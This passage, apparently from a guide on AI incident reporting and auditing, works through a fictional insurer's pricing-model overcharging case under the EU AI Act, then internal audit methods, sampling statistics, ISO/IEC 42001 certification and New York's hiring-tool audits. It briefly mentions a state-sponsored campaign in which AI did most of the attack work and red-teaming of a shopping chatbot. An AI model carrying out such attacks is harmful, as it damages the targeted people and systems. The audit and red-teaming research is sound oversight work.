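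Article 73 also restricts repairs. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching the model off does not alter the system, but replacing the March version with the February one could, because the draft counts software updates to the components involved as alterations. The provider should therefore have sent the first report before 20 April, when the February version came back into use, and kept an intact copy of the March version.

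### A first report before the cause is known

The Act allows a provider to send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. On the morning of 14 April, a useful first report would have fitted on one page:

- The provider's pricing model, in the version installed on 2 March, quoted about 420 recent arrivals roughly 18% more than comparable applicants. The number is provisional.
- The insurer switched the model off at 11:50 on 13 April, and staff are quoting from a rate table.
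- The new version handles missing medical records differently. This is the likely cause, but engineers have not yet tested it.
- The provider does not yet know whether other people with missing records, or customers of other insurers, paid too much.
- The next update will follow on 17 April.

The word "provisional" matters because engineers had found another 60 people by 15 April. A company that presents its first estimate as fact will seem to have hidden something when it corrects the number, and may be tempted not to correct it.

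### Other duties on the same day

Data protection law would not have required the insurer to report the overcharging as a breach. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The pricing model used the right people's data but calculated an incorrect price. That may break other data protection rules, but it does not trigger the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach.

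A customer-service chatbot is normally not a high-risk system, so Article 73 of the AI Act would not apply to the one that showed 300 customers' medical records to a stranger. But under data protection law, the insurer would have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and it would have to tell the 300 customers without undue delay because the risk to them is high.

Financial companies must also report major technology incidents to their supervisor under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the leak might qualify. Where DORA applies, the Commission's draft limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, so that a company need not report the same outage twice. The overcharging would still have to be reported because it concerns fundamental rights. The chatbot's supplier may also have to report. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience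 Act* page, makers of digital products have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting since 11 September 2026.

The insurer's plan should list these deadlines in a one-page table, with the name of each authority and a link to its form. One person should send all the reports, so that the supervisor and the data protection authority receive the same figures.

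### What the templates ask for

Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's template with two proposals: the OECD's common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, and one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

| | Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Identification: EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | Setting: how people use it, how autonomous it is, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets |
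| The cause | Two open questions: what went wrong, and the likely cause | Fixed categories, such as human error, misuse or overreliance, and whether AI was a direct cause or one factor | Detailed categories from the start |
| The harm | Mainly harm to users | Harm to many groups, such as children, businesses or trade unions | Severity, and also how often the harm occurs, whether anyone can remedy it and whether people could have opted out |

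The Commission's form would be the easiest to complete on 14 April, since it leaves the definitive cause to the final report. It would also be the least informative for comparing incidents across companies, because people answer open questions in different ways. The OECD's categories are better for statistics but encourage people to guess. On the first day, the insurer might have ticked "human error" because nobody had tested the update, and that label might stay in the authority's database permanently.

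The focus on users is a weakness for systems like the pricing model, because its users are the insurer's staff and the harm fell on applicants, who never used it. Another weakness is that the Commission asks when an incident ended without defining the end, so the insurer should give separate dates for containment, repair and closure.

### Whether companies should report near misses

The EU requires reports only of actual harm. In CSET's 2025 proposal, Dixon and Frase want companies to report every incident, however minor, and near misses. The main argument for this, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, is that some harms look trivial one at a time but become severe in aggregate. In the overcharging example, a single insurer might put an extra €36 down to a quirk in its data, but an authority that heard the same from five insurers would suspect the provider. Other high-risk industries track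 near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used equivalent.

The argument against a broader reporting duty is that the reports would swamp everyone. In its draft, the Commission defends a narrow duty as a way to filter out reports that call for no action. But the burden on authorities may be smaller than it sounds. If 5,000 companies each reported two near misses a week, authorities would receive about 520,000 reports a year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would occupy roughly 80 full-time staff, or about three per EU country.

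The quality of the reports is a harder problem. An authority can learn almost nothing from "An underwriter corrected a quote of €2,000" unless it also knows the model, the version and how often this happens. A company that checks its quotes carefully would also report more near misses than one that never checks, so it would appear more dangerous. If reports could lead to fines, managers would soon classify fewer events as near misses. Aviation deals with this partly through confidentiality. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report near misses voluntarily to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports.

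A general duty to report each near miss therefore seems premature. A duty limited to events that could have been catastrophic is easier to justify, and California's clause on deceptive models is a narrow version of it. A confidential yearly count of other near misses, by system type and version, would reveal most of the patterns with much less effort. No jurisdiction has tested such a count for AI, and it would be only as reliable as the companies' own logs.

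### What organisations are seen to do

Most incidents reach the public through the news, and two studies have used news reports to examine how organisations respond. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a repository called AIAAIC. One media article represented each entry. A language model extracted the responses that the article described, and the researchers classified 6,893 of the entries. They started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, drawn up at MIT, and found that it left out much of what happens after a failure. They added four categories:

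- corrections and restrictions;
- legal, regulatory and enforcement action;
- financial and market measures;
- avoidance and denial.

These additions account for about 40% of the nearly 24,000 labels, and roughly four in five of the classified entries have at least one. Lists of recommended safeguards are therefore a poor guide to what follows an incident in public, which often involves lawyers, regulators and money. Some of the responses also come from outside the company, such as lawsuits and regulators' orders. Popchanovska and colleagues classify denial separately from measures that reduce risk, arguing that denial can prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need.

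Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked more closely at fewer cases. The AI Incident Database then held 962 incidents, and its editors had tagged reports as responses in 48 of them. The researchers read all 638 reports on those 48 incidents. The editors had meant the tag for official statements by the developer or deployer, but 97% of the tagged reports were something else. Many described what victims, parents or legislators did. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, who often blamed somebody else. For instance, when a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer pointed out that customers could adjust the tool themselves.

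Richards and colleagues found only five official, proactive responses. (They give the number of tagged reports as both 163 and 64, but only 163 fits the 97% figure.) The five included Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay and a report by a security robot's maker after the robot collided with a 16-month-old boy. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

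In this sample, companies did not respond more readily when they were clearly responsible. The same organisation had built and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Tentative evidence also suggests that organisations get better treatment than individuals. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month when the victim was an organisation, whereas the users Tay had insulted got the blog post. With so few cases, this could easily be chance.

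Neither study can show whether a response worked. Journalists usually write in the days after an incident, when a company has announced a change but not yet made it. Popchanovska and colleagues counted announced commitments and advice to users as responses, and did not check whether anyone carried them out. To judge a response, a researcher would need to know how often the harm occurred before and after the change, and how many people used the system in each period. News reports seldom include these figures, and they rarely mention that a harm has stopped. Coverage also favours surprising cases and well-known companies, so a successful repair at a small insurer would probably never enter a database.

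A newspaper that covered the insurer's refunds on 27 April would have reported a shutdown, an apology and a promise of better monitoring. It could not have reported whether the new alarm worked, because nobody would test it until 1 September. After writing to the people it overcharged, the insurer could publish a short account of what happened, who was affected, how other customers can check their premiums, and what it will change and by when. In September it could add the test result, even if the alarm fails.

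## Carrying out an internal audit

Since the overcharging incident of April 2026, the insurer has added a price alarm, a rule for testing new model versions and a question that call handlers ask people who complain. The managers who made these changes think they work, but an internal auditor has to check that, and also check whether the insurer has missed other incidents in the meantime. EU law requires most insurers to have an internal audit function, so the insurer already has a head of audit, who has examined claims payments and investments but never an AI system.

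### SMACTR, an early procedure

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out one of the first full procedures for auditing AI from inside a company. Outside auditors usually had to test a finished product by sending it inputs and studying the outputs, often after it had harmed people. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wanted auditors who could also see the training data and interview the engineers before launch. They borrowed methods from aviation, medical devices and finance, and named the procedure SMACTR after its stages.

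| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which company principles apply | Review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built which part, interview them and start listing ways the system could fail | Map of the people involved; interview notes; list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Gather the records the developers should have kept | Checklist; descriptions of the model and its data |
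| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways listed, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Test results; risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | Repair plan; file of past decisions; summary report |

The paper applies SMACTR to two invented clients of a consultancy. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors find that about 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger, and that the booth may not work for people who smile differently, including some autistic people. They suggest more varied training data and an automatic trigger that customers can choose to turn on. The other client wants a tool to screen families for child abuse, where a missed case can lead to a child's death and a false alarm can break up a family. The auditors may advise this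 client to cancel the project, which is much easier before launch than after.

Since both clients are fictional, the paper shows how an audit would run but not how well it would work. It also doesn't explain how a company should choose which systems to audit. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal the results for different groups have to be, but have no general answer. The insurer has set a limit of 5% for its prices.

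### Deciding what to audit

Internal auditors in most industries spend their time where the remaining risk is highest. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapt this approach to developers of the most capable models. It also suits a company with three AI systems and one auditor:

1. **Understand the organisation.** The auditor reads the board papers, the AI policy and the supplier contracts, and learns that the insurer depends on AI for pricing, claims and customer service.
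2. **Assess the risks.** Each risk gets a score for likelihood and impact, a note of whether it is growing and the date when somebody last assessed it.
3. **List what could be audited.** The auditor traces how each risk could lead to harm and marks every point where a control should stop it. For unfair premiums, these points are the test before an update, the weekly alarm, the handling of complaints, the power to switch the model off and the refunds.
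4. **Set the plan.** The auditor proposes which of these to audit, when, and for how many days, and the board approves it.

The insurer's incident process is one of the last defences against nearly all the risks on the list, and nobody independent has tested it, so the auditors examine it first. In their sample plan for an AI developer, Gomez and colleagues give 100 days each to tests for dangerous cyber capabilities and to the filters that block harmful outputs, then 80 days to incident response. The insurer can spare 25 days.

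Risk scores are less exact than they look. In Gomez and colleagues' sample risk register, three of the five risks tie at 15 points, so the auditor has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which are growing and which nobody has assessed yet.

The plan also needs frequent revision. The profession's standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. Gomez and colleagues cite two reports from Anthropic to show how fast risks can change. In August 2025 the company described cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. Three months later it described a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Revising a plan takes a few hours of the head of audit's time, so it takes far less time than auditing more often.

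### Level, staff, frequency and access

Auditors can examine a model itself, the systems around it or the people who make decisions about it. Gomez and colleagues compare these three kinds of audit by what they cost, how much they disrupt releases and how soon their results go out of date.

| Level | What auditors check | Cost | Friction | How fast results go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reflect the model's real behaviour, and whether its safeguards hold under attack | High | High | Fast |
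| System | Whether logging, access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use | Medium | Medium | Moderately |
| Governance | Whether the right people make the decisions, with the right information | Low | Low | Slowly |
| All three together | Whether a problem at one level shows up at the others | High | Medium | Slowly |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement and include no measured costs. The order is plausible, since attack methods change faster than companies' governance committees. But a cheap governance audit relies mostly on interviews and documents, so the auditor may approve arrangements that don't work. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit bureau, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. The insurer's audit will be mainly at the system level,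 with some governance questions about who can stop a model.

A company can staff an internal audit with its own auditors, a contractor, or a mix of both. Its own auditors know how the company works in practice and can read sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". A contractor can start quickly and has seen many other companies, but knows little about this one's technology and may hesitate to criticise a client who also buys its consulting. For AI developers, Gomez and colleagues prefer a mix, in which an internal head of audit runs the programme and hires specialists for particular tests. The main drawback is the coordination this requires. A company can also change its arrangement later, as Monzo, a British online bank, did when it went from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024. The insurer's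 head of audit hires a data scientist for five of the 25 days, after checking that she has never worked for the pricing model's provider.

High-risk areas normally get an audit every year, and low-risk ones every two or three years. Quarterly audits give more current results, but they take engineers and safety staff away from the work that keeps the system safe, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for exceptional periods, such as the months after a serious incident. If an unexpected problem arises, a quick review of six to eight weeks can give limited assurance. Continuous auditing uses programs that test controls all the time. The insurer could run one every night to check that somebody has approved each model version in use. These programs hardly disrupt anyone's work once they are running, but they are expensive to build and need auditing themselves.

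How much the auditors can conclude depends on what they may see:

- **Structural information**, such as policies, organisation charts and board minutes, shows what the company intends.
- **Procedural information**, such as playbooks and system documentation, shows whether the controls are well designed.
- **Operational information**, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether people follow the procedures.
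- **Technical information**, such as logs, code and model weights, shows whether the automated controls work.

Technical access is the most useful kind for auditing a model, but also the most dangerous to give, because a thief could use stolen weights without the developer's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest having auditors work on isolated computers that they can't copy anything from, and limiting their time and number of queries. Auditors who still can't see what they need should offer only limited assurance and explain which evidence was missing. The insurer's sensitive material is medical histories, and auditors can run most of the tests on the copy without names that investigators used in April.

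### Scope and criteria

The insurer's audit takes place in October 2026 and covers every report that reached the AI incident contact from 1 April to 30 September. The criteria are the incident plan, the 5% limit on price gaps and the corrective actions from the review of 7 May. Before looking at any records, the auditor has the incident lead confirm these criteria in writing, so that nobody can later dispute what the plan meant.

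The audit does not cover how well the chatbot resists malicious instructions, and the report to the board has to state this prominently. Otherwise, board members might take a good report as reassurance on that point too. Galdon Clavell and colleagues handle such gaps well by leaving a visible empty slot in the audit scheme when they recognise a way a risk can arise but have no test for it yet. One of their empty slots is for the leaking of one customer's data to another, the harm the insurer fears most from its chatbot.

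For each control, the auditor checks the design and then the operation. The design of the off switch is sound if the plan names someone who can use it alone, such as the head of pricing, and a deputy for when that person is away. To test its operation, the auditor arrives unannounced while the head of pricing is on holiday and asks the deputy to stop a test copy of the model.

### Following an incident from start to finish

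The incident log has 400 records for the six months: one serious incident, 23 minor ones, and 376 near misses and reports that staff decided were not incidents. The auditor follows all 24 incidents from the first signal to the final check. The people under audit wrote the incident records, so at each step the auditor looks for evidence from somewhere else. For the overcharging, this produces the following:

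| Step | Independent evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Call recordings and the complaints queue | The record gives 13 April, but a customer had complained about the same overcharge on 18 March |
| Severity | The plan's criteria, applied again by the auditor | "Serious" was right |
| Containment | The pricing server's own log | The model's last quote was at 11:50 on 13 April, as recorded |
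| People affected | A new search of the stored quotes | 480, as recorded |
| Refunds | Bank records for 25 of the 300 customers who had bought a policy | All 25 correct |
| Repair | The price comparison for the version of 8 June, which the data scientist reruns | No group above the 5% limit |
| Check of the correction | A new test of the alarm, with a different hidden error from the one on 1 September | The alarm went off |

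The wrong date for the first signal made the insurer's response look much faster than it was. Managers had told the board that the insurer stopped the model within three hours of learning about the problem. The insurer took 26 days, counting from the complaint that a call handler closed on 18 March, and roughly 250 of the 420 recent arrivals received their inflated quotes in that time.

### What a sample can prove

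The 25 correct refunds are weaker evidence than they look. If 10% of all the refunds were wrong, each refund the auditor picks at random would have a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 25 are right would be 0.9^25, or about 7%, and the audit would then miss the problem completely. If 5% were wrong, the chance of 25 correct refunds would be 28%.

To rule out a defect rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs to check at least 59 records and find no defects. If 5% of records were defective, the chance of a sample of n records containing no defects would be 0.95^n, which falls below 0.05 when n exceeds log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

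| Share of records that are defective | Chance that 25 random records are all clean | Clean records needed to rule it out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the auditor chooses records at random from the complete list, instead of accepting a selection from the incident lead or taking the first ones in the file. It also assumes that the definition of a defect is fixed before anyone examines the records. Finally, the formula treats the log as very large compared with the sample. For a log of 376 records, 54 clean ones would be enough, so 59 is slightly more than necessary.

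The least realistic assumption is that the auditor recognises every defect. If the auditor misses one in five, a sample of 59 records from a log in which 5% are defective will appear clean about 9% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample 74 records for the same confidence.

The auditor samples 59 of the 376 records that staff had not classed as incidents and rates each one again from the original evidence. Three should have been classed as minor incidents under the plan's criteria, including one in which the chatbot told a customer the wrong waiting period for dental treatment. The best estimate of the error rate is therefore 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 12%. The auditor must not discard the three records and draw replacements. Looking for what they have in common is more useful. All three came in at weekends, when a deputy with no training in the severity scale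 was on duty, so the auditor also reads the rest of the weekend reports.

### Incidents that nobody logged

Sampling the log cannot reveal incidents that were never recorded in it, so the auditor also checks the complaints. The plan requires staff to send the AI incident contact any complaint that two similar people got different prices. The insurer received about 2,600 complaints in the six months, and the auditor searches them all for words such as "neighbour", "same age" and "unfair". The auditor reads the 180 that match and finds four that staff should have sent to the contact but did not.

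A word search misses complaints that use different words, so the auditor also reads a random sample of 150 from the other 2,420 and finds one more case. At that rate, there would be about 16 cases among the 2,420, but because the sample contained only one, the real number could be anywhere from one to about 90. The auditor reports that range instead of the 16.

All five complaints had come in by email or through the website, but the insurer had added its new question only to the telephone script. The testers in August had telephoned, so both of their reports got through and the corrective action passed its check.

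As well as checking complaints, the auditor compares the incident log with unusual refunds, the provider's fault notices and the servers' records of unplanned stops. Each refund, notice and stop should have a matching entry in the log or an explanation for why it has none.

### Findings

A useful finding compares what should have happened with what did happen, explains the difference and leads to a change that somebody can check. The auditor's three main findings are these:

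| What the insurer requires | What the auditor found | Why it happened | Agreed change | How the auditor will check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody installs a new version of the pricing model before the head of pricing has signed a comparison of prices | The version of 14 September went live two days before she signed | The provider can install updates without the insurer's permission | By 31 December, installation requires a code that only she and her deputy hold | Try to install a version on a test copy without the code; compare the server's list of versions with the signatures |
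| Complaints about unequal prices reach the AI incident contact | At least five did not | Only the telephone script has the new question | By 30 November, the head of customer service adds it to the web form and the email replies | In February, send four test complaints and repeat the search |
| Someone responds to a price alarm within one working day | One of two alarms waited nine days | The head of data was on leave and had no deputy | By 15 November, alarms also go to the incident lead | Set off an alarm during the head of data's next holiday |

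The late signature is the most serious finding, even though the September version turned out to be fine, because an untested update caused the April incident and the next update could cause another. Galdon Clavell and colleagues label findings as isolated, focal or systemic so that readers can tell a single lapse from a general weakness. The unanswered alarm may be isolated, but the gap in the complaints process affects everyone who writes instead of calling.

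Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding about an AI developer's incident process. In the sample, the company had deleted the conversations surrounding an incident on its normal schedule, before investigators could read them. The recommendation is to keep flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days. Their format has fields for the risk rating, the impact, the managers' response and the owner. It would be worth adding a field for how someone will confirm that the change worked, which the format lacks.

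Managers choose the changes, because the auditor has to check them later. Managers may also reject a finding, in which case the report to the board should include their reasons.

### Follow-up

A finding stays open until the auditor has seen the new control working. An email from the head of customer service announcing the new web form is not enough to close it. The auditor cannot test some controls immediately. The rule on new versions, for example, must first be applied to at least one real update.

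Equifax also shows the risk of not following up on an audit. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2019 report, the company's own auditors reviewed its software patching in 2015 and found more than 8,500 known, unfixed vulnerabilities. Equifax never carried out a follow-up audit. Two years later, attackers got in through an unpatched vulnerability and stole the data of about 147 million people.

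The simplest remedy for overdue findings is to send the board a list of them every quarter, showing how many times each deadline has moved. Managers can decide to accept a risk, but one of them should have to sign the decision. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires the head of audit to take the matter to the board if the risk seems too great for the company to accept.

For generative AI, a finding also has to contain enough detail for someone to repeat the failure. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, interviewed four practitioners about what they need from audits of shopping chatbots. The practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had covered, and to be able to repeat a successful attack after the chatbot had been fixed. A summary such as "the chatbot recommended a dangerous product" is too vague to let them repeat the attack. The audit file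 should include the whole conversation and the model version, and the auditor should repeat the attack many times before closing the finding.

### What AI developers have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the documents in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The researchers, all from the organisation SaferAI, used 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. On internal audit the companies scored as follows:

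| Score for internal audit | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Microsoft |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, xAI |
| 0% | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI |

Even the best score reflects one fairly general promise. Microsoft's framework falls under the company's normal governance, which includes independent internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors examine the AI risks or only check that staff follow procedure. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, promises internal audits of compliance with its policy. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

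The scores measure published commitments, not practice. A score of zero means that a company's framework does not mention internal audit, but the company may still have an internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies, so Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA almost certainly employ internal auditors. Outsiders cannot see whether those auditors ever look at AI safety. A score can also overstate what a company does. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

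Stelling and colleagues think that governance is one of the easier areas to improve. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI developers would not have to invent these roles.

Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since then, including Anthropic, which published a new version in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but adds that they sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". It advises Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to create a way to audit its framework. The index grades risk governance as a whole and doesn't grade internal audit separately, so it can't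 show how many of the seven zeros remain.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is newer than the document that Stelling and colleagues scored, describes a response plan for AI safety incidents. Under the plan, investigators determine the root cause, scope and impact of each incident, and the company then works on longer-term solutions. An auditor could test this by choosing past incidents and checking whether each file records a root cause. But the framework makes retrospectives optional, since OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", so an auditor could hardly treat a missing one as a breach.

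European rules also gently encourage this. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign and document responsibility for assurance, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Gomez and colleagues note that the results must reach the board or a similar body, but each company can decide who does the checking, so a developer could sign and comply without an internal audit department.

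### Independence and skill

Internal auditors depend on the company they check and share its interests. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. This seems right for the public, who usually don't see the report. But a board that wants to know whether the off switch works can find out sooner and in more detail from an internal auditor than from most outsiders.

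The usual protection is that only the board can cut the audit budget or dismiss the head of audit. Gomez and colleagues add a cooling-off period for engineers who become auditors, so that they don't assess controls they recently designed. For outside auditors of AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a ban on the lead auditor owning shares in the company. The ban would be hard to apply to internal auditors at companies that pay their staff partly in shares, but the reason for it is just as strong, because an auditor whose finding delays a major release could lose a lot of money. Paying the audit team entirely in cash would remove much of the problem.

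Few people know both auditing and machine learning. An accountant may accept a meaningless accuracy figure, and an engineer may test a model well but keep no record that others can check. Gomez and colleagues expect AI developers to have the technical knowledge but lack experience in planning and reporting audits, and contractors to have the opposite problem. Pairing the two, as the insurer did, is the obvious solution. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires an outside review of every internal audit function at least once every five years.

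AI tools can supply some of the missing skill, but people can accept their output too readily. Park and colleagues had 71 people try to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. With help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But participants often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. If the insurer's auditor uses such a tool on the 59 sampled records, she should write down her own rating of each one before looking at the tool's.

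## Commissioning and judging an external audit

Outsiders seldom see an internal auditor's report and may doubt the auditor's independence, so some organisations also commission an external audit. The term covers services that support very different conclusions.

| Service | What the auditor examines | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system for AI | The organisation has procedures for governing its AI and generally follows them | Whether a particular model is accurate, fair or safe |
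| Legally required audit | The figures that a law prescribes | Somebody independent calculated these figures from these data | Any harm the figures do not measure |
| Third-party assurance of safety claims | A developer's evidence and reasoning about its models | An outsider who saw the evidence finds the claims justified | Evidence the outsider did not see, and anything that changed later |

Whoever commissions an audit should start from the decision it has to inform. A certificate is some help if the insurer wants to know whether its provider manages updates properly, but if a regulator wants to know whether recent arrivals still pay too much, somebody has to test the prices.

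### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Certifiers audit in two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In stage 1, their auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has adopted and justifies those it has left out. They also check whether the organisation already carries out internal audits and management reviews, so internal audits have to start before certification. In stage 2, the auditors interview staff and sample records to find out whether people do what the documents describe.

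If the auditors find a major nonconformity, such as a high-tier system that nobody has assessed for risk, the certifier must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. For a minor one, such as a single late review, the certifier can accept a correction plan and check the result at the next visit.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance visit at least once a year and carries out a fuller audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance visits cover only part of the management system, but the certifier always checks internal audits, management reviews, complaints and the organisation's response to earlier nonconformities. If the system has seriously broken down, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

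Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, so the rules try to limit the conflict of interest. A certifier may not advise a client on building its management system. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have taken part in the audit.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. The audit team must understand AI and its risks as well as management systems, and the certifier must allow enough time for the amount and kind of AI work the client does. National accreditation bodies check certifiers against these standards, but accreditation is usually voluntary, so a customer should check that the certifier has it and that it covers ISO/IEC 42001.

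If the provider of the insurer's pricing model had held such a certificate in March 2026, the auditors would have looked for a procedure for testing new versions and sampled test records. If the provider had released 20 versions in a year and skipped the tests for one, auditors who sampled four would have had a 20% chance of picking that one. Even a sample that caught every skipped test would not have prevented the overcharging, because the provider's test records had almost no gaps and the March version could have passed.

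The standard also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as fair. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that it requires a systematic assessment of impacts but gives little guidance on how to measure fairness. One certified insurer could therefore tolerate a 5% price gap between groups, and another 25%.

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, seven months before three overlapping faults degraded Claude's answers. The certifier's job was to examine Anthropic's procedures, not the quality of Claude's output, so the faults do not show that the certifier did poor work.

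The insurer should read a certificate's scope before relying on it. A certificate that covers only the provider's claims software is of little use to a customer of the provider's pricing model. The insurer should also ask for the statement of applicability, because the provider may have left out the control on telling users about incidents.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

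The central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men:

- selection rate for women: 200 / 1,000 = 20%
- selection rate for men: 300 / 1,000 = 30%
- impact ratio for women: 20% / 30% = 0.67

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women, but not age or disability.

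The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and may continue to use the tool. But since 1978, US regulators have used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so the same figure could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. An employer with a poor result therefore has an incentive to conclude that the law does not apply to its tool.

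The ratio can exaggerate bias or hide it. If the tool had selected two of only ten women and three of only ten men, the ratio would also be 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 1. Employers must publish the number of applicants, so a careful reader can spot this. A more serious problem is that an auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men at one employer, and the reverse at another of the same size. The combined rate is 25% for both sexes, so the published ratio is 1.

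*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

Those numbers do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly: the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool counts and need not publish their decision. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The good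 ratios are equally hard to interpret, because employers with bad ones may have been less likely to publish.

The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025) reviewed the responsible city department, which relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's general hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

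Few job applicants know that a tool has rejected them, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will miss most violations. A better law would require employers to register every screening tool and explain why they consider any tool exempt. An inspector could then check a sample of the claimed exemptions.

### Assurance levels for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable models make claims that no fixed calculation can check, for example that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. Much of the evidence for these claims is confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and others, proposes that independent auditors with secure access to non-public information verify the claims and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as emotional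 dependence on AI.

Brundage and his co-authors define four AI assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they verify claims continuously and could detect attempts by the company to deceive them. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The higher levels depend partly on methods that don't exist yet.

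An assurance level describes how thorough the audit was, so a high level does not mean the company is safe. A company could do badly in an AAL-3 audit and well in an AAL-1 audit in the same month. The level matters most when the company supplies the evidence. If the company hands over an export of its incident log, an AAL-1 auditor might check the entries for consistency. An auditor who had to rule out deception would also need to establish that nobody had removed entries before the export.

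The levels are a proposal, and no study has tested whether two audit teams would assign the same level to the same work. Stating the level on a report's cover would still be useful, because a two-week document review and a year of work inside a company can now both be called an "independent assessment".

### A prototype tested on two systems

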